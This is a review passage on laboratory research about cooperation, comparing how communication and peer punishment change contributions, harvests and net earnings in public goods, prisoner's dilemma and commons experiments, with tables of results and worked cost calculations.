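Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find that talk increases cooperation but differ on how much. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, covered 35 years of experiments and found a significant increase. Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Researchers usually explain this gap by what writing leaves out, such as facial expressions, gaze and tone of voice, according to *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024).

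A newer meta-analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), found an average effect less than half as large as Balliet's. It covered six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Its supplement reports an effect of 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59), from 191 estimates in 76 studies. If recent experiments rely more on chat, that could explain part of the drop. Results also vary widely between experiments, and the expected range for a new one is −0.69 to 1.62. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, talk reduces cooperation in about a fifth of cases.

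Talk helped more where individual and group interests conflicted more. Jin and colleagues measured the conflict with an index: each player's gain when everyone cooperates instead of defecting, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game. A lower value means a sharper conflict. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, the index is 12/36, or 0.33. If each token contributed returned 0.7 to every member instead of 0.4, the index would be 0.75, and the estimates imply that the effect of talk would be about 0.4 standard deviations smaller.

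Groups that cannot talk usually do worse when interests conflict sharply, which leaves more room for talk to help. That does not mean people keep their word better when temptation is greater, since the Indiana players broke more agreements when they had 25 tokens than when they had 10.

### Understanding the game and agreeing on a plan

Hoenow and Pourviseh tested several explanations in a public goods game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Some groups did not talk beforehand, some discussed the game, and some discussed an unrelated topic before they knew there would be a game. Villagers who discussed the game contributed more and understood it better, but their better understanding did not account for their higher contributions. A player who understands the game better also sees more clearly that free riding earns more.

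Talk seems to do more than help players coordinate, since otherwise exchanging numbers should work almost as well as conversation. In a 1997 experiment by Wilson and Sell, described by Hoenow and Pourviseh, players could tell one another only how much they intended to contribute. They contributed less than players who could not communicate at all. Stating intentions had no benefit in two other experiments either. But players who announce numbers have not agreed on anything, so these results do not rule out an effect of promises.

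### Promises and group identity

In a well-known 1977 experiment, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleagues McTavish and Shaklee had some groups discuss the dilemma they faced and others discuss only how incomes were distributed in a US state. Groups that discussed the dilemma cooperated more than silent groups, but groups that discussed incomes did not, so getting acquainted was not enough to increase cooperation.

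In *Explaining discussion-induced cooperation* (1988), Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes divided people into two subgroups and varied which subgroup would receive the money that a member gave away. Discussion within a subgroup raised giving when the money went to that subgroup, but not when it went to the other one. If discussion simply awakened a general sense of duty, it should have raised giving in both cases. Promises predicted cooperation only in groups where everyone had promised, which suggests that a promise works as part of a joint agreement.

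These findings are consistent with two explanations. People may cooperate because discussion makes them identify with the group, or because it activates social norms, such as the norm of keeping promises. Bicchieri (2002) argues for the norms explanation in *Covenants without Swords*.

The Namibian results suggest that closer relationships matter too. Villagers who had discussed the unrelated topic contributed more than those who had not talked, though less than those who had discussed the game. The first group had not yet heard of the game when they talked, so they could not have made promises about it. Unrelated talk raised contributions mainly among people who were not already socially close. Dawes's participants, by contrast, knew about the dilemma and were forbidden to discuss it. Hoenow and Pourviseh suspect that such a ban may itself affect behaviour.

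Neither kind of talk changed what the Namibian villagers expected others to contribute. This doesn't fit well with an explanation based on reciprocity, since a conditional cooperator should give more only after coming to expect more from others. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people may keep a commitment because they feel they ought to.

### When players cannot see one another's harvests

If agreements depend on players checking that others keep them, talk should work less well when harvests are hard to see. Marco Janssen of Arizona State University tested this with a foraging game. Five students moved figures around a grid of 841 cells, 210 of which held tokens worth 2 cents each. Every second, an empty cell had a 1% chance of growing a new token if all eight neighbouring cells held tokens, and proportionally less if fewer did. A fully surrounded cell had about a 45% chance of refilling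 within a minute, and a cell with one neighbouring token had about a 7% chance, so a group that stripped the field early got little regrowth. Janssen estimated the best possible harvest at about 665 tokens in a four-minute round.

Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, had 22 groups play three rounds with a four-minute text chat before each and three rounds without chat. Half the groups began with the chat rounds. In nine groups, players could see the whole field and everyone's total harvest. In the other 13, they could see only what lay within six cells of their own figure.

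Groups with a full view harvested about 52 more tokens with each further round of talk, compared with about 20 more for groups with a limited view. Groups made the same kinds of agreement in both conditions, such as leaving isolated tokens to regrow, but players with a limited view took more of those tokens when nobody was close enough to see. A few groups gathered in the middle of the screen at the start of a round so that everyone could check that the others were waiting.

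Groups with a limited view did better at first, harvesting more in the first round than groups with a full view (p = 0.08), perhaps because conditional cooperators took longer to notice that others were harvesting fast. But without communication, their harvest then fell by about 30 tokens a round, compared with a statistically insignificant 6 for groups with a full view.

### When talking takes time from harvesting

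In *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) added 22 groups that could chat only during the harvest, so players had to stop collecting tokens to type. In groups with a limited view, a message reached only players within six cells of the sender. The table covers groups that began with three silent rounds, and its two lower rows are averages calculated from the published group results.

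| Chat in the last three rounds | Groups | Tokens per silent round | Tokens per round with chat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before harvesting, full view | 5 | 271 | 480 | 77% |
| While harvesting, full view, message reaches everyone | 7 | 345 | 433 | 25% |
| While harvesting, limited view, message reaches only nearby players | 5 | 333 | 388 | 17% |

All 12 groups that got chat during the harvest did better once they had it, although they sent only about 11 messages a round, compared with 54 in groups that could chat beforehand. Their relative gain was significantly smaller than that of the groups that chatted beforehand, but they started from a higher level and, with a full view, ended only 47 tokens behind. Chatting took time away from harvesting, but that is only one possible reason for the smaller gain. These players also had no chance to agree on a plan before the harvest began,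 and the experimenters ran the two sets of sessions two years apart.

The last row is weak evidence on talk that reaches only some members, because those players also saw less of the field. The direct tests found no significant difference between full and limited views among groups with the same kind of chat. This weakens the case that a limited view makes talk less effective, though the trend over rounds in Janssen's earlier analysis supports that case. The coalition calculations for the investment game suggest that leaving people out of an agreement matters most when they can harvest heavily.

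The group that improved most, by 61%, sent just 14 messages in three rounds. Most of the messages urged others to share or wait, without a detailed plan. Janssen and colleagues suggest that such messages may convince others because the sender gives up harvesting time to write them. But they found no evidence that players who sent messages earned less than those who did not, so the sacrifice may have been small.

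### Does restraint last after talk ends?

The Indiana groups benefited less from a single discussion than from repeated meetings. The foraging experiments also give mixed evidence on how long agreements last. In Janssen's experiments, groups that began with chat harvested significantly less once they could no longer use it. Of those that had chatted while harvesting, nine out of ten harvested less.

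DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2021), in *Motivational foundations of communication, voluntary cooperation, and self-governance*, found no significant decline after chat ended. They had 41 groups of four students play three silent rounds, three rounds with text chat and three more silent rounds. In the last three, groups harvested an average of 358 tokens a round. The best strategy would have yielded about 548, and harvesting as fast as possible about 232. Unlike the groups in Janssen's experiments that lost their chat, these groups had seen the resource collapse before they first talked, which may have made them value the agreement more.

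DeCaro and colleagues surveyed the players just before the final silent rounds to see what predicted continued restraint. Trust was the best predictor in their main model. Groups that scored one point higher on a seven-point trust scale later harvested about 48 more tokens a round. Groups whose members approved more strongly of their agreement also harvested more, but approval no longer predicted the harvest once the model included trust. This fits the idea that approval helps by building trust. The model accounted for 47% of the variation between groups. The content of the agreement, such as dividing the field into private plots or waiting before harvesting, made no detectable difference.

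The survey does not establish that trust caused the restraint. Players answered it after three rounds with communication, so those in groups that had already done well had more reason to trust one another. Trust also had a correlation of 0.92 with a general feeling that the situation was safe and predictable, so the survey can hardly separate the two.

### Praise and rebuke

In the Indiana sessions, scolding an unknown offender often seemed to get him to comply again. DeCaro and colleagues found less support for rebuke. Each of their groups used about 15 social sanctions, which included both praise and criticism, and more than half were praise. Groups that relied more on praise harvested more in the final silent rounds, while those that relied more on shaming, warnings or threats generally harvested less.

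In one group, a player immediately broke a tentative agreement to divide the field. The others shamed and warned him, but he continued. Two of them eventually took tokens from his plot, and then everyone abandoned the agreement. In this case he broke the agreement before anyone rebuked him, so the link between harsh words and poor harvests probably exists partly because groups with offenders have more to complain about.

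Criticism was associated with lower approval of the agreement mainly in groups where fewer members had explicitly backed the group's decisions. DeCaro and colleagues conclude that a fair decision makes later criticism legitimate. But groups averaged 3.56 supporters out of a possible four, so the evidence on groups with fewer supporters comes from a small part of the sample.

### Where talk achieved little

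Buckley and colleagues compared the Indiana results with a similar investment game of their own, in which 12 players had 28 tokens each. In one version, the players met in a computer chat room before every round. With talk, the yield was 65% of the maximum in the first five rounds, then 46%, then 39%. Without talk, it was 38%, 29% and 27%. The advantage of talk shrank by more than half, even though players could renew their agreement before each round. Only four groups played each version.

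Greater temptation doesn't obviously explain why talk worked far less well here than in the 10-token Indiana game. The Nash equilibrium uses 86% of the players' tokens and the optimum 46%, which is similar to the Indiana game. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the larger group, the switch from face-to-face talk to chat, or the larger number of possible choices may explain the difference. Since all three changed at once, their effects can't be separated by comparing the two games.

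### What remains unexplained

The content of a group's discussion is a poor predictor of its success. DeCaro and colleagues sorted every line of chat by topic and found that the frequency of each topic was only weakly related to the results, probably because most groups discussed the same things. Janssen and colleagues also found no clear link between success and the number or type of messages, though the most successful groups often combined commitments with statements about what everyone should do.

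The evidence on trust is also hard to reconcile. In DeCaro's experiment, average trust rose from 2.5 to 5.4 on the seven-point scale, while the Namibian villagers contributed more after talking but did not expect more from others. DeCaro's players rated their trust after watching one another harvest for three rounds, so it may have come from seeing others keep the agreement rather than from the talk. Trust gained this way would explain why restraint can outlast talk, but not why people keep their word in the first round, before they have seen anyone else do so.

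## Does punishment by peers pay for itself?

People who do not trust one another may still cooperate if they expect others to punish free riders. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested this in 1986 with a public goods game in which players could choose to fund a system of sanctions (described in Ramalingam et al., 2014, *An individualistic approach to institution formation*). Fehr and Gächter instead let players punish one another directly, as in the Indiana sessions with fines, and many later experiments copied their design. As in Indiana, the cost of punishing can leave a group poorer even if its members cooperate more.

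### The Zurich experiment

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play their four-person public goods game. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more, up to 30 tokens for all ten. Targets learned how many points they had received but not from whom.

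Forty students, the "partners", each stayed in the same group throughout. The computer put the other 72, the "strangers", into new groups every round, so punishers had little chance of benefiting if the people they punished behaved better later. Even partners could not build personal reputations, because the screen listed the other members in a new random order each round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
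|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When punishment was allowed, contributions stayed high even in the last round, when a selfish player would neither punish nor expect others to. In groups that kept the same members throughout, 82.5% of players gave everything in that round, while 53% of the same players gave nothing in the last round without punishment.

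Players saw individual contributions only in the rounds with punishment, and the Indiana experiments with fines had the same weakness. But Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which players saw individual contributions and could not punish. Contributions in those sessions were no higher than when players saw only the total, so visibility alone does not explain the effect.

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest of their group, and punished them more the further they fell short. A partner who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Three points would already make free riding unprofitable, since they would cut a lone free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 he would earn by contributing everything. Partners who had been punished for giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round 89% of the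 time, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. Among strangers, the figures were 78% and 3.8 tokens.

### Anger and altruism

Economists call punishment altruistic when the punisher pays for it and gets no material benefit. Punishment among the strangers came close to this, since any improvement in a target's behaviour probably benefited a different group. Elster (2005) describes later work by Fehr and Gächter in which no two players met more than once, and contributions still rose over time when players could punish. The word "altruistic" here refers to who pays and who benefits, and the punisher's motive may not be altruistic at all.

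Fehr and Gächter proposed that people punish out of anger. They found that free riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators, especially when the free rider fell far below the group's standard. Anger would also make the threat of punishment credible, because an angry player may pay a fee to punish when a selfish one would not.

People seem to want to punish for its own sake. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players did not learn about punishment until the session was over, so punishing someone could not improve that person's behaviour during the game. The paper reports slightly more punishment under this rule.

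It is less clear whether such people act on behalf of others. *Do humans really punish altruistically* reports an experiment in which victims of unfair treatment punished the offender but witnesses did not. The witnesses mainly felt envy of the offender's gains. In a public goods game, everyone who contributes is a victim of the free rider, so the Zurich results do not establish that people would pay to punish someone whose free riding had cost them nothing.

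### How long the costs take to recover

Most later experiments use a simpler rule, in which each token spent on punishment takes three from the target. Suppose a member of a four-person group with a return of 0.4 spends 3 tokens to punish a free rider, who loses 9, leaving the group 12 tokens poorer. If the free rider then contributes all 20 tokens each round, the project pays out 32 more tokens per round, for a net gain of 12. The group recovers its loss in one round and gains 12 more tokens in each later round.

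Few targets raise their contributions that much. The average increase among the Zurich partners was 4.6 tokens, which would add only about 2.8 tokens a round to the group's earnings, so the group would need more than four rounds to recover the 12. A loss of 9 tokens is also too small to deter a purely selfish player, who gains 12 by free riding. To make free riding unprofitable for such a player, punishers would have to spend more than four tokens each time.

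The costs of punishment therefore come before the benefits, which arrive once the threat is credible and players seldom have to carry it out. Fehr and Gächter found this pattern over ten rounds. Partners who could punish at first earned less than partners who could not, but they earned more from the fourth round on, and about 20% more in the last. Among strangers, those who could punish were ahead only in the last two rounds, by about 10% at the end.

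Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested longer games in 2008, with 207 people in fixed groups of three. Each token a player contributed returned half a token to every member of the group, and players knew whether they would play 10 rounds or 50. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports the averages. In the 10-round game, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per round than those who could not, but earned 4.7 less. In the 50-round game, they contributed 9.6 tokens more and earned about 3 more.

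We can also calculate the cost of punishment from these figures. With three players and a return of one half, each extra token contributed raises the group's total earnings by half a token. The 3.6 extra tokens in the short game therefore added 1.8 to the average player's earnings, so punishment must have used up about 6.5. In the long game, the extra contributions added 4.8 and punishment used up about 1.8. Players in the long game contributed more and punished less even in the first ten rounds, so expecting a long future changed their behaviour from the start. Gächter's explanation, in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, is that free riders know there are punishers in the group, so "punishment just works as a threat". In the last round, though, average earnings fell sharply.

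*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a similar rise over time in a later experiment. Groups that could use costly punishment earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval, but their earnings then rose steadily. Earnings showed no such trend in groups that could express disapproval privately, and they fell in groups that could express it publicly.

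All these games give players a fresh endowment every round, so a heavy loss in one round does not reduce what anyone can contribute in the next. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) question that assumption with the example of a band of hunters. Punishing a lazy hunter weakens both him and the punisher, which may make the next day's catch smaller and leave everyone weaker still. If early punishment has this effect, the lost output could cancel the long-run gain.

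### Do people who punish come out ahead?

A group may gain from punishment even if the punishers lose. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) compared punishment's effects on the group and on the punishers, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 104 participants. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (or 3 in a second version), or defect, taking 1 unit from the partner. Some participants had a third option, paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

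The option to punish raised the share of choices to cooperate from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second, but it did not significantly change average earnings in either. People who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished. When a partner defected, low earners were more likely to punish, while high earners tended to defect in return. So the top earners did not avoid punishing just because they met cooperative partners.

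Punishment had little time to produce a net gain. Each act of punishment destroyed 5 units, and on average only three more rounds followed. In the first version of the game, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gained the pair 2 units a round, or 6 units over three rounds. Even if punishment had always restored cooperation immediately, the average net gain would have been only 1 unit, and Dreber and colleagues report that it usually did not restore cooperation. The potential gain was larger in the second version, where moving to mutual cooperation gained the pair 4 units a round.

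*When Punishment Pays* objects that the design differs from most others in two ways. First, players could punish only instead of cooperating, whereas in a public goods game they choose a contribution and then decide whether to punish. Second, with only two players, withdrawing cooperation already targets the defector. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors along with the free rider, so being able to punish one person is more useful. A later experiment, *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), supports the narrower conclusion about pairs. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation after their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit.

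### Retaliation

The Zurich players could not tell who had punished them, but people outside the laboratory often can, and they may retaliate. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, tested whether punishment pays for itself in a longer game. In Melbourne, 120 students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every member, and each point spent on punishment took three from its target. Ten groups could not punish. Another ten had one chance to punish in each round, and members received new identification numbers every round so that nobody could take revenge for earlier punishment. In the last ten groups, members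 kept their numbers and saw who had punished whom, and punishment could continue within a round as long as someone kept punishing and could pay for it.

The table compares rounds 1–15 with rounds 16–30. The losses to punishment are calculated from the contributions and earnings.

| Version | Average contribution | Lost to fees and punishment, per player | Net earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
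| No punishment | 5.9, then 4.5 | – | 23.5, then 22.7 |
| One chance to punish | 12.3, then 14.8 | 3.8, then 1.2 | 23.6, then 27.7 |
| Open retaliation | 12.7, then 12.5 | 4.2, then 3.2 | 23.5, then 24.3 |

Unlike in the 2008 experiment, players contributed about as much when they could retaliate as when they could not. But some groups feuded, so punishment stayed expensive. In the second half, groups that could punish but not retaliate earned 5 tokens more per player than groups without punishment (p = 0.03). Groups that could also retaliate earned less than 2 tokens more, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.88).

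This is weaker evidence against punishment than it may seem. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of punishment, the gap of more than 3 tokens was not statistically significant either (p = 0.33), and there were only ten groups on each side. The groups also differed in whether members kept their identification numbers. The feuds do show how punishment can remain costly after free riding becomes less common, because people punish one another for punishing.

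### Weak punishment and mistaken records

Punishment also costs more when each token spent takes less from the target. To remove the 12 tokens that a free rider gains in the four-person game, punishers must spend 12 tokens if each one removes one token (a ratio of 1 to 1), 4 tokens at 1 to 3, and 2 tokens at 1 to 6. The group's total loss, including the 12 tokens taken from the free rider, is 24, 16 and 14 tokens respectively. A lone punisher who converts the free rider into a full contributor gets back 8 tokens a round from the project, which recovers the fee in two rounds at 1 to 1 and within one round at the other ratios.

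Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied the severity of punishment and the accuracy of players' information. In their experiment, 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, with a return of one half. In each round, players contributed either all 20 tokens or none. In some groups, each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target, with a cap on the target's losses. In others, it took six, with no cap. In half the groups, a player who had contributed had a 10% chance of being listed on screen as a non-contributor. Players knew about these errors, and non-contributors were never listed as contributors.

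The losses in the table are again calculated from the contributions and earnings.

| Records | Punishment | Average contribution | Lost to fees and punishment, per player | Net earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.6 | – | 22.8 |
| Accurate | 1 to 3 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | 1 to 6 | 17.6 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Some false | None | 4.0 | – | 22.0 |
| Some false | 1 to 3 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 19.1 |
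| Some false | 1 to 6 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, stronger punishment led to higher contributions and earnings. But only 1-to-6 punishment raised earnings significantly above those of groups without punishment (p = 0.035). With 1-to-3 punishment, the gain was 0.9 tokens and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found a gain of about 3 tokens in a similar 50-round game, so a long game does not guarantee a large benefit even when everyone has accurate information. The all-or-nothing choice may explain part of the difference.

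When some records were false, punishment at 1 to 3 more than doubled contributions but lowered earnings by about 3 tokens. Ambrus and Greiner describe this loss as significant, but it is not significant in their simple comparison of group averages (p = 0.32). There is stronger evidence that false records made punishment less profitable. Groups that could punish at 1 to 3 earned 4.6 tokens less when some records were false than when all were accurate (p = 0.024), while groups that could not punish earned about the same either way.

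One reason is that false records give players cause to punish even when everyone contributes, so the threat of punishment keeps costing money. Even if all three players contribute in every round, at least one of them will look like a free rider in 27% of rounds. The share of "no contribution" records that are false rises as players contribute more often, and it passes half once more than 91% of choices are contributions. Players who had contributed and were punished anyway became less likely to contribute in the next round. At 1 to 3, punishment was also less effective at getting actual free riders to contribute, perhaps because they expected that they might be punished even if they did.

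### Who pays for the punishing?

When members leave the punishing to others, theorists call it second-order free riding. In the four-person example, turning a free rider into a full contributor gives each of the other three members 8 more tokens a round. After one round, the member who spent 3 tokens on the punishment is 5 tokens ahead, and the two who did nothing are each 8 ahead. As De Silva, Bednarik and Sigmund put it, the sanctioning system is itself a common good that people can exploit.

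Yamagishi's fund has the same problem, because players can leave others to pay into it, much as some Indiana groups struggled to raise money for a discussion. Players could also punish those who fail to punish, but that costs money too, so they can again leave others to pay. Engelmann and Nikiforakis's players could punish non-punishers when retaliation was open, but their groups still did not earn significantly more than groups without punishment.

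Anger can partly overcome the temptation to leave punishment to others, since angry people may punish without considering whether someone else would do it. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which a minority of fair-minded players, who are willing to punish, can sustain full cooperation among a selfish majority. If the selfish players believe the threat, they contribute, and the minority seldom has to pay to punish them.

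How many people will punish also depends on what it costs them. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, each "generation" of participants could pass advice to the next. When punishing was free, many participants chose it in every generation after the first. When it cost 1 cent, the number who chose it in one series fell to zero by the fourth generation, then recovered and averaged five over the last seven generations.

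## When does punishment help and when does it harm?

Peer punishment has raised net earnings in some experiments and lowered them in others, so its effect probably depends on other features of the game. Most public goods experiments make punishment easy to use and understand. After each round, play stops, everyone sees what each player contributed, and the players who gave least are the obvious targets. People who share a fishery or a forest rarely have such a pause or so clear a record.

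### Fines in a foraging game

Janssen, Holahan, Ostrom and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, tested talk and fines without the pause. They used the foraging game, in which five players collect tokens that regrow on a grid. The 165 participants, in 33 groups, played six four-minute rounds. In three rounds, a group could chat by text beforehand, fine one another, or do both. The other three rounds allowed neither, and about half the groups played those first. When fines were allowed, a player could pay one token at any moment to take two from someone else, as long as there were tokens left to harvest.

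Groups that began with the basic rounds stripped the field in about 90 seconds, leaving nothing to harvest for the rest of the round. They stripped it even faster in the second and third rounds. The table gives regression estimates of how much each rule changed a group's harvest from a starting level of about 298 tokens, before subtracting the cost of fines.

| Rule | Change in tokens per round | Standard error |
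|---|---|---|
| Talk in the current round | +92 | 23 |
| Fines in the current round | +4 | 22 |
| Extra effect of having both in the current round | +13 | 27 |
| Talk in the first three rounds | +121 | 17 |
| Fines in the first three rounds | −32 | 16 |
| Extra effect of having had both in the first three rounds | −17 | 26 |

Talk had a large effect, which grew by about 17 tokens with each further round of talk. Fines had no detectable effect, with or without talk, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 40 tokens to a gain of 48.

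The Indiana groups that could fine but not talk lost most of their earnings to fees and fines. In this experiment, the losses were small, because groups that could not talk used only about three fines a round, which destroyed about nine of nearly 300 tokens. The problem was that players who could not talk went on harvesting like everyone else after a fine, while players in groups that could talk slowed down.

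Janssen and colleagues argue that when players cannot talk, someone who is fined cannot tell whether they moved too fast, took too much or harvested in the wrong place. When groups could talk, players mostly fined people for breaking an agreement, so the target could guess the reason. Players who could not talk reported holding back from fining because they feared revenge. Revenge was uncommon, with fined players retaliating 13% of the time without talk and 9% with it.

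Fines may also have made cooperation less durable. Groups that could only talk at first harvested about as much after they lost that option, but groups that could both talk and fine at first harvested significantly less once they could do neither. The drop occurred only in groups that had used fines, and Janssen and colleagues suggest that fining gradually weakens agreements. But groups chose whether to fine. A group whose members were already breaking the agreement had more reason to fine, and its cooperation might have collapsed later anyway. The result also comes from only six groups that began with both options.

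### Do fines work differently in a commons?

It may be harder to know whom to fine in a commons game than in a public goods game. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, giving less than everything is always free riding. The investment game is nonlinear, meaning that the return on an extra token changes with the total, so players must know roughly which total is best before they can say who has taken too much.

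Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested fines in a nonlinear game, with and without non-binding talk. Fines did not raise cooperation or yield in either case. Talk was significantly more effective, and groups that could talk did not need fines. The Indiana groups did gain from fines after a discussion, but they could meet only once. Janssen's groups could chat before each of the three rounds, and they gained nothing from adding fines to talk.

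*Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2015) compared the usual public goods game with two nonlinear games, one of them a commons game. Punishment improved cooperation in the nonlinear games, but the effect was weaker and took longer to appear than in the usual game. A later replication gave a public goods game and a commons game equivalent nonlinear payoffs. Punishment raised cooperation about equally in both, and players earned significantly less than without it. These results suggest that nonlinear payoffs make punishment less effective, and that whether players give to a fund or take from a pool matters less.

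Fines may be more useful when talk alone cannot settle a conflict. In *Covenants before the swords*, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair studied groups whose members benefit unequally from cooperation, so the plan that earns the most in total may seem unfair to some of them. In these groups, combining talk and punishment significantly raised both cooperation and earnings.

### Counting the commons experiments

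A narrative review of 123 commons experiments from 1980 to 2021 counted how many papers found that a given rule improved the use of the resource.

| What the experimenters added | Papers that found an improvement |
|---|---|
| Talk | 24 of 24 |
| Quotas that players chose, once in force | 5 of 5 |
| Penalties or bonuses from the experimenter | 3 of 3 |
| A leader elected by the players | 3 of 3 |
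| Messages about how heavily the group was using the resource | 8 of 10 |
| Weakly enforced quotas from the experimenter | 2 of 6 |
| Peer punishment | 1 of 7 |

Punishment from outside did much better in this count than punishment by peers. When the experimenter imposes the penalty, no player has to pay a fee or fear revenge, and nobody can leave the punishing to others. But an outside penalty for one offence can increase another. In a 1989 experiment by Bell, Petersen and Hautaluoma, players could take tokens from the common pool or steal them from one another. Raising the chance of a penalty for overuse reduced overuse but increased stealing, and raising the chance of a penalty for stealing did the reverse.

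A count like this shows the direction of an effect but not its size, and gives a study of four groups the same weight as a study of forty. It can also make a real effect look absent when the samples are small. If peer punishment did help, but each study had only a 30% chance of detecting it, there would be about a one-in-three chance that only one of seven studies, or none, would find the effect.

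Talk has worked too consistently in commons games for luck to explain, but the published results may not be typical. The meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet implies that talk backfires in about a fifth of cases in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. If that were also true of commons games, 24 successes in a row would happen about once in 200 tries. Either talk is more dependable in commons games, or researchers have published fewer of the experiments in which it failed.

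The standards also differ between rows. The review credited peer punishment only when it substantially raised efficiency after subtracting its costs, though some of the other six papers did find that peer punishment reduced harvests. The experimenter bore the cost of enforcing outside penalties, so that cost was not deducted from the players' earnings.

### Varying fourteen features at once

Most of these experiments changed one or two features of a game and held the others fixed at values that differed between laboratories, so tallying their results can't show which features matter most or how they combine. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by varying 14 features of the public goods game in a single project. Their paper, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, was published in *Science* in April 2026.

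| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Punishment | On or off |
| Chat during the game | On or off |
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Number of rounds | Known or unknown to players |
| Return to each member per coin contributed | 0.06 to 0.7 coins |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where each player's coins start | Private account or common fund |
| Other players' earnings | Visible or hidden |
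| Identity of punishers and rewarders | Revealed or hidden |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Target's loss per coin spent on punishment | 1 to 4 coins |
| Reward | On or off |
| Target's gain per coin spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

Alsobay and colleagues ran pairs of games that were identical except that players could punish in only one of them. In the first wave, they spread 320 conditions evenly across the possible combinations and ran each once, which covered many kinds of game but measured each one poorly. In the second wave, they drew 20 new pairs at random and ran each of the 40 games 8 to 12 times. Altogether, 7,100 people recruited online made 147,618 decisions about contributing, punishing and rewarding.

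In the study by Alsobay and colleagues, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. They measured welfare as the share of the possible gain from cooperation that each group kept after the costs of punishment. A group scores 0 if nobody contributes, and 1 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second, it fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be chance (p = 0.056).

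The extra contributions alone would have raised the score by about 0.07 in the first wave and 0.08 in the second. If rewards stayed about the same, punishment must have used up around 0.15 and 0.12 of the possible gain. Punishment also had less room to raise contributions than in Zurich, because these players gave nearly three-quarters of their coins even when nobody could punish them, far more than Fehr and Gächter's players did.

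The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. Alsobay and colleagues sorted the first-wave games into 20 clusters with similar features. In the cluster where punishment helped most, it raised the score by 43% (from 0.56 to 0.80). In the cluster where it did the most harm, it lowered the score by 44% (from 0.78 to 0.44). In the second wave, where games were better measured, the effect ranged from a 29% increase (0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% reduction (0.72 to 0.40).

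The paper's headline range of +43% to −44% probably exaggerates the true differences. The 43% comes from a cluster of 17 games, 8 with punishment and 9 without. The highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates are also usually extreme partly by chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between games account for 34% to 37% of the variation in the measured effects, and sampling error for the rest. Still, punishment probably did not have the same effect in every game (p = 0.048 in the second wave).

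### Can anyone predict the effect?

If the differences follow a pattern, a model trained on some games should be able to predict the results of others. Alsobay and colleagues trained five statistical models on 150 pairs of games from the first wave. Each model used a game's features and a group's earnings without punishment to predict earnings with punishment, as a percentage of what full cooperation would bring. The researchers then tested the models on the 20 pairs from the second wave.

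The best model was an elastic net, a linear regression that includes every feature and every pair of features, then shrinks or drops the weights of those that add little. Without this shrinking, the regression would easily fit noise, because there are so many pairs of features and only 150 examples.

For comparison, 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games, and 500 online participants made forecasts from the same information.

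| Forecast for the 20 new pairs | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.5 |
| Average forecast of the online participants | 6.4 |
| Average forecast of the academics | 6.5 |
| The first-wave average every time | 6.6 |
| No effect of punishment | 7.1 |
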